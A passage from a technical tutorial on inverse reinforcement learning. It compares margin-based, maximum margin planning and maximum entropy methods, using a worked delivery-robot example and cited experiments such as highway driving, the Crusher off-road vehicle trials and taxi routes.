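| Style | Time in collision: expert | Time in collision: learned | Weight on collisions | Weights on left, middle and right lanes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nice | 0 | 0.0001 | −0.0767 | 0.0077, 0.0078, 0.0318 |
| Nasty | 0.1167 | 0.1332 | 0.2340 | 0.0092, 0.0487, 0.0576 |
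| Right lane nice | 0 | 0 | −0.1056 | −0.0573, −0.0386, 0.0929 |
| Right lane nasty | 0.0600 | 0.0569 | 0.1079 | −0.0487, −0.0666, 0.0590 |
| Middle lane | 0.0600 | 0.0542 | 0.0094 | −0.2765, 0.8126, −0.5099 |

Abbeel and Ng judged that the algorithm reproduced every style "qualitatively" and that the weights generally made intuitive sense. The policy learned from the middle-lane driver matched that driver's lane choice exactly, but the one learned from the nasty expert spent 32% of the time in the middle lane, compared with the expert's 47%.

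The algorithm ran for 30 rounds each time, and then someone who knew the intended style selected a policy by inspection. The table lists the weights that generated the selected policy, so that person in effect chose the reward too. There was no numerical true reward to test the result against. The experiment is strong evidence that the method can produce a policy in the right style, but weak evidence that its rule for choosing weights finds the right reward.

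The middle-lane driver's collision weight of 0.0094 is an example of the difference. This driver was supposed to ignore other cars, so the intended weight is zero. But ignoring other cars led to collisions 6% of the time. If the policies already in the collection hit fewer cars, a small positive weight on collisions helps separate the expert from them. This explanation is a guess because the paper doesn't list those policies, but the margin problem does work this way.

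The collision weight is harmless on this highway because the weight on the middle lane is 86 times as large. It would matter much more on a single-lane road, where the lane features are the same whatever the car does. Running into the car ahead could then earn more reward than avoiding it, depending on the weights for the other distances, which the paper doesn't report.

### The delivery robot under a margin rule

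The delivery example is small enough to show the same effect in full. The expert's behavior is again E = (1, 0.9), and the alternatives are the bare corridor, B = (1, 0.1), and wandering, A = (0, 0.1). With weights (w_d, w_c), the expert's leads are

over A: w_d + 0.8w_c
over B: 0.8w_c

The margin is the smaller of the two leads, so it can't exceed 0.8w_c. For unit weights, this bound is largest when all the weight is on carpet, so the largest-margin weights are (0, 1), with a margin of 0.8. Under the true reward, (1, 0), the lead is 1 over A and 0 over B, so the margin is 0.

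The algorithm itself doesn't start with both alternatives. It starts with one arbitrary policy, and the inferred reward depends on which one.

If the algorithm starts with A, the weights point from A to E, in the direction (1, 0.8), or (0.78, 0.62) after scaling to length 1. The planner finds that E has the highest score, 1.34, and adds it to the collection. The distance to the expert is now zero, so the algorithm stops. If it starts with B, the direction is (0, 0.8), which scales to (0, 1). The planner again returns E, and the algorithm stops.

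| Alternatives in the margin problem | Inferred weights | Margin | Margin of the true reward | New building: deliver | New building: loiter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.78, 0.62) | 1.28 | 1 | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| B | (0, 1) | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | (0, 1) | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Both runs copy the expert perfectly and satisfy the guarantee with ε = 0. In the new building, the robot delivers under the first run's reward but loiters under the second's. The starting policy was arbitrary, and nothing in the training building would show that it mattered.

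Starting with a policy as bad as A does not always fix the problem, because the answer also depends on the units of the features. The limit on length treats all weights alike. If the designer records a delivery as 0.5 instead of 1, the direction starting from A becomes (0.5, 0.8), which scales to (0.53, 0.85). Delivering in the new building is then worth 0.27 and loitering on the carpet 0.85, so the robot loiters.

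### Why the true reward has no margin

The result for B doesn't depend on the particular numbers. Let w* be the true weights, and suppose the alternatives include a policy π′ that does the task exactly as well as the expert, so w* · μ(π′) = w* · μ_E. The margin of w* is the expert's smallest lead over any alternative under those weights. The lead over π′ is zero, so the margin is at most zero. If any weights put the expert ahead of every alternative, their margin is positive, and the rule selects weights of that kind instead of w*.

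The extra margin has to come from something other than the task. Split the selected weights into two parts,

w = c · w* + u

where c is a number and u is perpendicular to w*. Let d = μ_E − μ(π′) be the difference in features between the two equally good policies. Since w* · d = 0,

w · d = c · (w* · d) + u · d = u · d

The expert scores higher than π′ entirely because of u, the part of the reward unrelated to the true reward. Any incidental feature that distinguishes the expert from π′ can create this difference in score.

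This doesn't prove that the selected reward will miss the task, because c may still be large. But the rule does nothing to keep c large once bad policies score far below the expert. Only the nearest alternatives limit the margin, and a policy that already does the task well is often nearer to the expert than one that fails. In the delivery example, including A as an alternative alongside B changes nothing, because A is further away. Strict inequalities in Ng and Russell's optimality condition exclude the true reward for the same reason. Maximum margin planning, a later method, requires a smaller margin over behavior that resembles the demonstration.

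The argument also holds only if no mixture of the alternatives matches the expert's feature expectations. Zahavy and colleagues proved that the largest possible margin over all policies is the distance from μ_E to the set of feature expectations that policies in the environment can achieve. That distance is zero when the expert's feature expectations are known exactly and the learner can reproduce the expert's behavior. The zero reward then solves the margin problem as well as any other reward. Once the algorithm has succeeded, the margin rule no longer selects a useful reward, and the only informative weights come from an earlier round.

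If the learner can't reproduce the expert, the distance stays positive and the incidental feature stays in the reward. Christiano's example is a video game in which the human sometimes collects a star but the learner can't. The classifier may then learn that whoever collects a star is human. A learner trained to get stars may score very few points, even if it could have scored as high as the human.

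A delivery robot too heavy for carpeted floors would be in the same position. It can use only A and B, and the last row of the table applies however many rounds the algorithm runs. Under the weights (0, 1), A and B both score 0.1, so a planner might pick A and wander even in the training building. The matching step picks B, the mixture nearest to the expert. B does deliver, so the policy from the matching step is much better here than one planned from the inferred reward.

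Christiano suggests that the demonstrator inspect the classifier and change their behavior. If the classifier relies on stars, the demonstrator stops collecting them, and the classifier has to use another difference. This works when the learner's designers can recognize an incidental feature and the demonstrator can avoid it. Christiano expects it to be much harder when, for instance, the demonstrator and the machine take different kinds of paths through the game.

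### Varied demonstrations

An obvious objection is that the delivery robot saw only one route. Suppose the expert instead takes the carpeted route half the time and the bare corridor the other half. The expert's feature expectations are now (1, 0.5), and the leads are

over the carpeted route: −0.4w_c
over the bare corridor: 0.4w_c
over wandering: w_d + 0.4w_c

For the expert to be optimal, none of these can be negative. The first two force w_c to be zero, and the third requires w_d to be at least zero. That leaves only the zero reward and positive multiples of the true reward. The proportions don't matter, so one trip in a hundred by the bare corridor would be enough, provided the learner knows that the expert is exactly optimal.

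Varied demonstrations remove the carpet reward from the feasible set, but the algorithm can still report it. If the algorithm starts from the bare corridor, its first weights are again (0, 1). The planner returns the carpeted route, an equal mixture of the two routes matches the expert exactly, and the algorithm stops with its weights still at (0, 1). If it starts from A, it takes one more round and ends with (0.62, −0.78), which penalizes carpet. In a building where every delivery route is entirely carpeted, a robot using these weights would not deliver the parcel, since delivering scores −0.16 and waiting on bare floor scores 0.

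The problem is easy to fix here by solving the margin problem once more, against all three policies and with weights of length exactly 1, which gives (1, 0). The final margin is zero, but the length requirement excludes the zero reward, and every other reward of length 1 makes the expert suboptimal.

Real demonstrators aren't perfectly optimal, though, and how much a rare trip counts depends on how a method allows for mistakes. Ovinnikov, Bykovets and Buhmann (2024), in *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations*, found that pooling demonstrations from different experts can itself create misleading correlations. Their grid had three routes between opposite corners. Most demonstrations used one route, and very few used the third. A maximum-entropy method, which also matches feature expectations but does so with the most random behavior possible, overfitted the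 demonstrated routes and partly failed to recover a meaningful reward. Penalizing large weights didn't solve this.

Ovinnikov and colleagues got a better reward by keeping the groups of demonstrations separate and penalizing features that fitted some groups but not others. They also tested a version for larger problems on five simulated walking and running robots. They inferred a reward, changed the robots' body mass, and trained new policies on the reward. The penalty improved performance on three of the robots over a wide range of mass changes and didn't reduce it on the other two. The method relies on the experts sharing a goal but differing in their habits, so it can't penalize a habit they all share.

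### Choosing the features

The zero-margin argument also fails if the list of features contains nothing incidental. Suppose the only feature is whether the delivery robot delivered the parcel. Its value is 1 for E and B and 0 for A. Starting from A, the algorithm gives delivery a positive weight, and a robot with this reward delivers in the new building. Starting from B, the algorithm stops at once because B already matches the expert, so it infers no reward and fails to learn the task. In neither case can it reward an incidental feature such as carpet, because the list doesn't include one.

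Abbeel and Ng ran a version of this test on their grids. When they gave the algorithm the locations of the blocks with nonzero rewards, but not the sizes of those rewards, it needed fewer recorded runs. They measured performance on the original grid, so they didn't test whether the weights would transfer to another.

Knowing only the sign of each weight is less demanding. Syed and colleagues assume that more of every feature is better, or at least no worse. For a car, the designer would list the absence of collisions as a feature, which rules out a positive reward for collisions. The assumption also lets the learner outperform a bad expert, because any policy that beats the expert on every feature is better under every permitted reward. By contrast, Christiano points out that exact feature matching reproduces every quirk of the expert that the features can measure. Sign constraints wouldn't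 help the delivery robot, though, if its designer listed carpet as a possible benefit.

Irrelevant features also cause problems in practice. Levine, Popović and Koltun (2010), in *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tested several algorithms on a simulated highway with many irrelevant features. For a "lawful" driver, Abbeel and Ng's method mispredicted the expert's action 38.6% of the time, only slightly better than a random baseline's 42.7%. The learned car's average speed was 1.05, compared with the expert's 2.41. A method that builds its own features from those relevant to the demonstrations mispredicted 22.9% of the time and reached an average speed of 2.31. Results for an "outlaw" driver were similar.

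These numbers don't contradict the guarantee, because the method had not matched the expert's features. Its feature expectations were 0.202 away from the expert's, compared with 0.220 for the random baseline. The results do show that a person who supplies every available measurement and relies on the algorithm to work out which ones matter may get neither a good reward nor a good imitation.

Levine, Popović and Koltun later tested transfer directly in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*. They inferred a reward in one grid of colored objects, used it to plan in four new grids, and measured the loss under the true reward. They expected an algorithm that used the wrong features to do badly in the new grids even if it did well in the original. Abbeel and Ng's projection method was among several that did consistently worse than the three methods in the main comparison.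 This may be partly because the true reward in these grids depended on combinations of features, which no weighted sum of features can represent.

Someone still has to decide which features are relevant, and the demonstrations alone may not show which ones are. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) uses language to identify them. In its task, a robot arm carries a mug past a table, a laptop and a person, and a 19-number state records their positions and rotations. The demonstrator adds an instruction such as "Stay away from the laptop." A language model marks which of the 19 numbers are relevant to the instruction, and training penalizes any reward that changes when the other numbers change. If the instruction is just "Stay away", the language model compares the demonstration with the shortest path to infer what the demonstrator meant.

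Hwang and colleagues report up to 15% better performance than earlier methods that learn from language and demonstrations, with up to 4.7 times less data. They use a penalty instead of deleting the unmarked numbers because the language model can mark the wrong ones, and a deleted number could never affect the reward.

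## Maximum margin planning for outdoor robots

Abbeel and Ng's margin problem requires the same lead over every alternative, so it does not select the true reward when some alternative does the task as well as the expert. *Maximum Margin Planning* (Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich, 2006) instead requires the expert to beat very bad alternatives by a lot and nearly acceptable ones by only a little. The designer writes a loss function that specifies how bad each alternative is.

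An outdoor robot's perception software turns camera and laser readings into a description of the terrain. Its planner then searches for the path with the lowest total cost through a map that gives every cell a cost (a negative reward). Engineers usually designed the conversion from terrain to costs by hand, adjusting many parameters and watching how the robot behaved. Ratliff and colleagues wanted to learn the conversion from example paths instead.

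### A margin that grows with the loss

Each training example i consists of a map, a start, a goal and a demonstrated path y_i. Let f(y) be the feature totals along a path y, such as its length on road and on grass, so that its total reward is w · f(y). The loss L_i(y) is zero for the demonstrated path and never negative for any other. The method solves

minimize (λ/2)‖w‖² + (1/N) Σ_i ζ_i
subject to w · f(y_i) + ζ_i ≥ w · f(y) + L_i(y) for every path y and every example i

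where N is the number of examples. The slack variables ζ_i allow an example to miss its margin at a price, and λ sets how much small weights matter compared with slack. With no slack, the demonstrated path must beat each alternative by at least that alternative's loss.

The preference for small weights replaces Abbeel and Ng's limit on the length of the weight vector. Without this preference, a reward that scores the expert only slightly above the alternatives could be scaled up to meet any margin.

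A map has far too many paths to list, but only the one with the largest w · f(y) + L_i(y) matters for each example. If the loss is a sum over the states and actions on the path, linear programming can express this maximum through a value v_i(s) for each state:

w · f(y_i) + ζ_i ≥ v_i(start)
v_i(s) ≥ reward(s, a) + loss(s, a) + Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) v_i(s′) for every s and a

The result is a quadratic program whose size grows in proportion to the number of state-action pairs and examples. (Any discount is already included in P.)

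### Training by calling a planner

Even this program is too large for many maps. Ratliff and colleagues therefore rewrote it so that an ordinary planner could do most of the work. At the optimum, each ζ_i is exactly as large as the worst violation in its example. Substituting that violation for ζ_i removes the constraints and leaves the hinge-loss form:

c(w) = (λ/2)‖w‖² + (1/N) Σ_i [max_y {w · f(y) + L_i(y)} − w · f(y_i)]

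This function is convex, but it has kinks where the maximizing path changes. The subgradient method handles them by following the slope of whichever path is currently the maximum. Each round has three steps:

1. Add the loss to the current reward map.
2. Run the planner on the result to get a path y_i* for each example.
3. Update the weights, with step size α: w ← w − α[λw + (1/N) Σ_i (f(y_i*) − f(y_i))].

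The update raises a feature's weight when the demonstrated paths contain more of it than the planned paths do. Adding the loss raises the scores of bad paths during training, so a demonstration that still scores highest does so by a margin. The experiments used A*, a standard shortest-path algorithm that needs positive costs. An extra step after each update can enforce this by setting weights with the wrong sign to zero.

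The bracket in c(w) is also an upper bound on the loss of the path the robot will actually take. Call that path y°. It has the highest reward under w, so w · f(y°) is at least w · f(y_i), and

L_i(y°) ≤ w · f(y°) + L_i(y°) − w · f(y_i) ≤ the bracket

A small value of the training objective guarantees that the robot's paths have a small average loss on the training maps. For maps that arrive one at a time, Ratliff and colleagues also showed that the total loss over n maps is at most ‖w*‖√(n(1 + ln n)) if some weights w* meet every margin and the features are suitably scaled. The average loss per map then falls toward zero as n grows.

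These guarantees concern the designer's loss, whereas Abbeel and Ng's concerned the true reward. Ratliff and colleagues say their method makes no assumption about whether a true reward exists. They aimed to reproduce the demonstrator's behavior on new maps with new starts and goals.

### The delivery robot under different losses

In the delivery example, the expert's behavior E leads wandering, A, by w_d + 0.8w_c and the bare corridor, B, by 0.8w_c. Let A have a loss of 1, and suppose that the loss counts departures from the expert. B reaches the right place over the wrong floor, so it gets 0.5. Without slack, the constraints are

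w_d + 0.8w_c ≥ 1
0.8w_c ≥ 0.5

The lead over B requires w_c to be at least 0.625, and the lead over A then requires w_d to be at least 0.5. The smallest weights are therefore w_d = 0.5 and w_c = 0.625, and with these weights the robot loiters in the new building.

If the designer regards any delivery as acceptable and gives B a loss of 0, the constraint for B becomes w_c ≥ 0. The shortest vector that satisfies the constraint for A is then (1, 0.8)/1.64, or about (0.61, 0.49), and with these weights the robot delivers.

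| Loss for A | Loss for B | Inferred weights | New building: deliver | New building: loiter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | (0, 1.25) | 0 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 0.5 | (0.5, 0.625) | 0.5 | 0.625 |
| 1 | 0 | (0.61, 0.49) | 0.61 | 0.49 |

The top row uses the same margin for every alternative. The survey *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) includes a version that also does this, requiring the expert's action to beat every other action by one unit, with slack. The change from delivering to loitering happens when the loss for B exceeds about 0.44.

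All three rows use the same demonstration and differ only in the designer's opinion of the bare corridor. The knowledge that only delivery matters therefore enters through the loss.

The first few updates show where the carpet weight comes from. In this example, the weights start at zero, B has a loss of 0.5, and the updates use a step size of 0.6 and ignore the small λw term. The planner first picks A, which has the largest loss, and the update moves the weights to (0.6, 0.48). With the loss added, E now scores 1.03, A 1.05 and B 1.15, so the planner picks B. B delivers the parcel, as E does, so this update leaves the delivery weight at 0.6 and raises the carpet weight to 0.96.

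A designer who doesn't think about the task is likely to end up with a loss of this kind. Ratliff and colleagues suggest counting the states that the planner visits and the expert did not. They got somewhat better results by smoothing the count so that paths near the expert's had a low loss, to allow for small errors in a drawn path. But a bare corridor on the other side of the building still has a high loss because it is far from the expert's route, however good it is for delivering parcels.

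Even the better loss doesn't recover the true reward. The weights (1, 0) now satisfy every constraint, but (0.61, 0.49) is shorter, because carpet also helps separate E from A. The weights also still depend on the units. If the designer records a delivery as 0.5 instead of 1, the weights become (0.56, 0.90), delivering is worth 0.28, and the robot loiters again.

Ratliff and colleagues list other ways to supply knowledge of the task. The designer can constrain the weights, for example by requiring the penalty for crossing one kind of terrain to be at least twice that for another, or can penalize the weights' distance from a prior guess instead of from zero. With a prior guess of (1, 0), even the loss of 0.5 for B gives weights of (1, 0.625), and the robot delivers. This works because the designer already suspected that delivery was what mattered.

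A formula could choose the margins instead. In *Learning in Inverse Optimization*, Zattoni Scroccaro, Atasoy and Mohajerin Esfahani (2023) study the related problem of inferring a cost function from an expert's solutions to optimization problems. They propose the "incenter", the cost vector whose angle from the boundary of the feasible set is largest, and argue that it is robust to noisy data. In the delivery example, choosing the incenter amounts to using the distance between two behaviors' features as the loss. The result is a direction of (0.43, 0.90), so the robot loiters. Because B is as good as E, the true reward lies exactly on the boundary, and the incenter is chosen to be far from the boundary.

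### Two styles on one map

In their first experiment, Ratliff and colleagues drew two paths on satellite imagery and trained a separate planner on each. The features were five color classes and smoothed versions of them, which carried information about nearby terrain. One path followed a road. *Maximum Margin Planning (MMP)*, the project page by Ratliff, Bagnell and colleagues, describes the other as moving quickly from the road into thick vegetation and staying under cover on the way to the goal. In a separate region of the map, the planner trained on the road path followed roads, while the other planned a route through the trees.

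The paper presents this result in pictures, without a score. The result does show that one set of features can produce very different costs, and that these costs carry over to terrain the demonstrator never crossed. However, nearly all the differences between the two styles were visible as color.

The second experiment used laser scans of the area taken from a helicopter. The features included the mean and spread of elevation, reflectivity and color, and the local shape of the ground. On regions held out from training, the learned path often matched the teacher's, and where it did not, it still avoided buildings and tended to follow roads rather than grass. The quantitative measure was the loss on these regions, which measured agreement with the teacher's path rather than safety or travel time.

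Ratliff and colleagues compared the method with two others. One was a classifier that predicted the next move from the terrain and the distance and direction of the goal. It typically predicted 70% to 85% of moves correctly, but its paths were poor and its loss was much larger than the other two methods' losses. Small errors accumulate along a path. If errors were independent, a classifier that was right 85% of the time would get 20 moves in a row right about 4% of the time.

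The other baseline learned costs from regions that a trainer labeled as low, medium or high cost. The trainer knew the planner well, could retrain after seeing the results, and had already seen the cost maps that maximum margin planning produced. Even with these advantages, the labels gave a cost map that looked right but produced significantly worse paths. This is good evidence for training costs through the planner that will use them, since a plausible cost map can still have the wrong ratios between terrains.

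### Nonlinear costs and the Crusher trials

A weighted sum works only if someone has supplied suitable features. In *Boosting Structured Prediction for Imitation Learning* (2006), Bagnell, Chestnutt and colleagues relaxed this requirement with classification and regression. In *Learning to Search* (2009), Ratliff, Silver and Bagnell developed a simpler method called LEARCH, which keeps the loss and the planner but changes the update. In each round, LEARCH labels terrain on the planned path +1 and terrain on the demonstrated path −1, fits a regression to the labels, and adds a multiple of the fitted function to the logarithm of the cost. Taking the exponential afterwards keeps every cost positive and allows costs to differ by large factors.

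The regression can be a neural network, a set of decision trees or a linear function. Even the linear version outperformed the original method in a test where the only features were blurred copies of a grayscale image. The original method's costs varied so little that its robot took the shortest path. LEARCH reproduced the expert's behavior on held-out terrain within six rounds. LEARCH's update also corrects for the scale of the features, which removes one source of the dependence on units.

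Ratliff, Silver and Bagnell used LEARCH to plan paths for Crusher, a six-wheeled off-road vehicle. People drew example paths on overhead images, and LEARCH learned a cost map for an area of about 60 square kilometers. A team member who had not worked on the overhead costs drew the test paths. The average loss on those paths was 0.551 with the learned map and 0.675 with a map engineers had tuned by hand.

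They also drove Crusher over the same courses with different maps and added up the cost that its onboard sensors assigned to the ground it crossed:

| Course and map | Distance (km) | Average speed (m/s) | Total cost | Highest cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, learned | 6.63 | 2.59 | 11,108 | 23.6 |
| 1, engineered | 6.49 | 2.38 | 14,385 | 264.5 |
| 2, learned | 6.01 | 2.32 | 17,942 | 100.2 |
| 2, engineered | 5.81 | 2.23 | 21,220 | 517.9 |
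| 2, no map | 6.19 | 1.65 | 26,693 | 224.9 |

With the learned maps, Crusher drove slightly further but incurred 23% less cost on one course and 15% less on the other. These trials are stronger evidence about the task than a comparison with drawn paths, because the score came from a separate system that engineers had built to keep the vehicle safe. The trials covered only two courses, but the program's sponsor also monitored more than 600 km of autonomous driving with LEARCH maps.

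### Imperfect demonstrations and the price of slack

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) objected in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that there may be no single reward under which the demonstrated behavior is both optimal and significantly better than every alternative. They said this happens quite frequently, either because the demonstrator makes mistakes or because the planner's model leaves out something the demonstrator cared about.

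Slack variables are the standard way to handle a suboptimal expert. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* explains their advantage by comparing maximum margin planning with Abbeel and Ng's program. If the expert is suboptimal, there may be no weights under which the expert scores higher than every other policy, and Abbeel and Ng's program can return w = 0 with a margin of t = 0. Slack lets maximum margin planning violate some constraints and still return a useful reward.

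For example, suppose the delivery expert makes five trips, two over carpet, two by the bare corridor, and one that ends in wandering. The average features are (0.8, 0.42). Under any nonzero weights, at least one of the three behaviors scores higher than this average, so Abbeel and Ng's program returns zero once it has collected all three. Maximum margin planning returns the true reward, (1, 0), if it receives the five trips as separate examples, with λ = 0.1 and a loss of 1 when one behavior delivers and the other does not, and 0 otherwise. The four deliveries meet their margins, and the wandering trip needs a slack of 2.

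The reply works here because most of the trips were good. If three of the five had ended in wandering, the same program would return (−1, 0), which penalizes delivery. The table shows the effect of other mixtures of good and wandering trips, again with λ = 0.1 and a loss of 1 for wandering.

| Demonstrated trips | Loss for the other delivery route | Inferred weights | New building |
|---|---|---|---|
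| 1 carpet, 1 bare | 0.5 | (0.5, 0) | deliver |
| 3 carpet, 1 bare | 0.5 | (0.5, 0.625) | loiter |
| 3 carpet, 1 bare | 0 | (1, 0) | deliver |

If the expert is assumed to be exactly optimal, a single trip by the bare corridor rules out the carpet reward. Allowing slack removes that assumption. With a loss of 0.5 for the other route, the program treats the one bare-corridor trip as a mistake and assigns it a slack of 1. With a loss of 0, the two routes no longer conflict, and the same four trips identify the true reward.

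Slack causes another problem, which Ratliff, Silver and Bagnell encountered in practice. People often draw paths a few percent longer than necessary, for instance by giving an obstacle a very wide berth. If the ground is the same everywhere, no positive cost can make the longer path optimal. Slack keeps the program solvable, but the example still affects every update. Suppose the drawn path crosses 12 cells of grass and the planned path crosses 10. The update lowers the cost of grass because the drawn path contains more of it, and the next update does the same because the planner still chooses the shorter path. In their illustration, one such example lowered the cost of grass so much that the robot could no longer reproduce a different, reasonable path.

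To fix this, they divided each path's visit counts by their overall size before comparing them, so the update disappears when both paths cross identical ground. They also replaced each drawn path with the lowest-cost path inside a corridor around it, so that small wobbles didn't count as preferences. Both changes reduced the loss on test paths, as long as the corridor was not too wide. The corridor makes the problem non-convex, so training can settle on a poor cost function, though they found the results satisfactory with more than a few examples. The designer also has to choose the corridor's width, which is another judgment about which departures from the demonstration matter.

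The declared bounds in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* are an alternative to slack. They prevent the program from discounting whichever trips most improve its objective, but the paper's recovery guarantees assume that the bounds don't exclude the rewards to be recovered. For example, under the true reward, the expert who delivers on four trips out of five falls short of the best policy by 0.2, so a declared bound of 0.1 would rule out the true reward.

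Later results on road routes support the concern about noise. Ziebart and colleagues' own method predicted taxi drivers' routes better than maximum margin planning did. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) says that maximum margin planning scales well because it only has to call a planner, but that it lacks robustness to real-world noise and has lost favor to probabilistic policies. In the paper's tests, maximum margin planning with linear rewards matched 42.4% of car trips exactly, compared with 42.7% for a hand-designed rule based on travel time and penalties. On two-wheeler trips, it beat the same rule by 46.9% to 44.8%.

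## Maximum entropy inference from taxi routes

Maximum margin planning relies on slack when a demonstrated trip conflicts with the reward it learns. In 2008, Ziebart and colleagues instead gave every path a probability that rises with its reward, and tested the method on taxi routes in Pittsburgh. A driver who usually takes the best road and sometimes a slightly worse one fits this model without slack. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call a later version of the method the most popular formulation of IRL.

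### The most random behavior that matches the expert

Abbeel and Ng's guarantee only requires the learner to match the expert's feature expectations, which very different behaviors can do. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, imagine a driver who covers 136.3 miles of interstate and crosses 12 bridges in a month. A model could match both totals by driving in circles on the interstate for 136 miles and crossing 12 bridges in a single trip, and avoiding interstates and bridges on every other trip.

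The principle of maximum entropy excludes such answers. Entropy, −Σ p log p, measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. With three possible behaviors, it is 0 if one of them is certain and log 3, about 1.10, if all are equally likely. Among all the distributions over paths that match the expert's features, the principle selects the one with the greatest entropy:

maximize −Σ_ζ p(ζ) log p(ζ)
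subject to Σ_ζ p(ζ) f(ζ) = f_E and Σ_ζ p(ζ) = 1

Here ζ runs over the possible paths, f(ζ) lists the feature totals of a path, and f_E is the expert's average. To solve the problem, attach a multiplier to each constraint, w for the features and η for the total probability, and set the derivative with respect to p(ζ) to zero:

−log p(ζ) − 1 + w · f(ζ) + η = 0

Solving for p(ζ) gives

p(ζ) = exp(w · f(ζ)) / Z(w), where Z(w) = Σ_ζ exp(w · f(ζ))

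The multipliers w act as reward weights, and w · f(ζ) is the total reward of a path. Two paths with the same reward are equally likely, and one extra unit of reward makes a path about 2.7 times as likely. The scale of the reward therefore matters, unlike in the earlier methods. Doubling the weights models a demonstrator who ranks paths the same way but chooses the higher-reward ones more consistently.

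The right weights are those that make the demonstrations most probable. The average log-likelihood of the demonstrated paths and its gradient are

L(w) = w · f_E − log Z(w)
∇L(w) = f_E − Σ_ζ p(ζ) f(ζ)

The gradient is the difference between the expert's features and the model's. If the expert drives more interstate miles than the model predicts, the update raises the weight on interstates. Maximum margin planning makes a similar update, but uses a single planned path instead of the average over all paths. When actions have deterministic outcomes, every local maximum of L is a global maximum. At a maximum, the model's features match the expert's, so Abbeel and Ng's guarantee applies to the resulting behavior.

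A road network has too many paths to list, so Ziebart and colleagues compute the average in two passes. The backward pass finds Z for each state by summing, over the available actions, exp(reward) times the next state's Z. Each action's share of that sum is its probability. The forward pass starts at the origin and uses these probabilities to compute the expected number of visits to each road segment.

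### Actions with random outcomes

The derivation so far assumes that the agent controls where it goes. When outcomes are partly random, path entropy includes randomness the agent did not choose. Gleave and Toyer show that maximizing path entropy then creates a bias toward actions with uncertain outcomes. For example, suppose a robot can take a door to one hall or an elevator that stops at either of two floors with equal chance, and no feature distinguishes the three possible paths. Path entropy is greatest when each path has probability 1/3, so the robot takes the elevator two times out of three.

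The 2008 paper avoided this bias by multiplying each path's weight by the probability of its random outcomes, an approximation that assumes randomness has only a limited effect on behavior. But the approximation favors gambles. If the door is always worth 0 and the elevator is worth 4 or −4 with equal chance, the elevator's weight is the average of exp(4) and exp(−4), which is 27.3, while the door's weight is exp(0) = 1. The model then predicts that the robot will take the elevator 96% of the time, as though the robot could choose the lucky outcome.

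Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, corrected this. Causal entropy adds up the randomness of each action given only what the agent has seen when it acts. Maximizing it leads to a softened form of ordinary planning. In Gleave and Toyer's discounted version, it is

Q(s, a) = w · φ(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)
V(s) = log Σ_a exp(Q(s, a))
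π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s))

If the second line took the maximum of Q over actions, this would be the standard algorithm for finding an optimal policy. The first line averages values, whereas the 2008 approximation averaged their exponentials, so the elevator's outcomes cancel and the robot chooses each option half the time. When every action has only one possible outcome, the two methods give the same result.

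The 2010 paper compared maximum causal entropy inference with maximum margin planning on a simulated helicopter. The demonstrations were five noisy attempts at hovering, each 100 steps long. No cost function made these flights optimal, and the controller from maximum margin planning performed poorly under the true cost. The controller from maximum causal entropy inference did at least as well as the demonstrations and often better. The setup guaranteed part of this result, because the true cost was quadratic and the method exactly matched the averages that a quadratic cost depends on.

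### A unique distribution, but not a unique reward

The entropy principle always selects a single distribution over paths. If two different distributions both matched the features and tied for the greatest entropy, an equal mixture of them would also match the features but have higher entropy, a contradiction.

The demonstrations may not determine the weights, however. Suppose every successful delivery in the training building ends at the front desk, and the designer records "ended at the front desk" as a third feature. This feature then has the same value as "parcel delivered" in every behavior the building allows. The likelihood depends only on the sum of the two weights, so it is the same whether the robot is rewarded for delivering parcels or for reaching the desk. In a building where parcels go to an upstairs office, a robot rewarded for reaching the desk would wait there.

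In an early abstract, Ziebart and colleagues say that the method removes the ambiguity about reward functions, and that it achieves nearly the expert's reward even when the exact reward function is unrecoverable. These statements are consistent only if the first is about behavior. Gleave and Toyer more cautiously consider it "(somewhat) justified" to interpret the multipliers as reward weights, because the softened equations resemble those of ordinary planning. As with the earlier methods, the data can also fail to determine potential shaping.

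The best theoretical argument for maximum entropy is also about behavior. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey proved that the maximum causal entropy distribution has the smallest worst-case prediction error, measured by log-loss, among predictors given only the expert's average features and how the environment works. This is a good reason to use it to forecast a driver's next turn, but it doesn't imply that the multipliers are the driver's goals.

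### The delivery robot with one demonstrated route

In the delivery example, the three behaviors are the carpeted route E = (1, 0.9), the bare corridor B = (1, 0.1) and wandering A = (0, 0.1). With all weights at zero, the model considers them equally likely, and their average features are (0.67, 0.37). If the expert only ever shows E, the first gradient is

(1, 0.9) − (0.67, 0.37) = (0.33, 0.53)

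Carpet gets a larger weight than delivery from the first update, because both alternatives have little carpet but only one fails to deliver. A planner with these weights loiters in the new building.

Further training makes this worse. The gradient is p_A for delivery and 0.8(p_A + p_B) for carpet, where p_A and p_B are the model's probabilities for A and B. Neither ever reaches zero, so both weights grow without limit. Since B and A differ only in delivery, p_B is exp(w_d) times p_A. The carpet weight therefore grows 0.8(1 + exp(w_d)) times as fast as the delivery weight. For small updates, adding up this growth gives the exact curve that the weights follow:

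w_c = 0.8(w_d + exp(w_d) − 1)

In the table, training time is the number of updates multiplied by the step size.

| Training time | Weights (delivery, carpet) | Scaled to length 1 | Probability of E | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | none | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| about 8 | (1, 2.17) | (0.42, 0.91) | 0.81 | 0.14 |
| about 290 | (2, 6.71) | (0.29, 0.96) | 0.995 | 0.005 |
| about 2 million | (3, 17.67) | (0.17, 0.99) | above 0.999999 | below 0.000001 |

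The direction approaches (0, 1), the same carpet reward that Abbeel and Ng's margin problem selected, even though the likelihood has no margin term.

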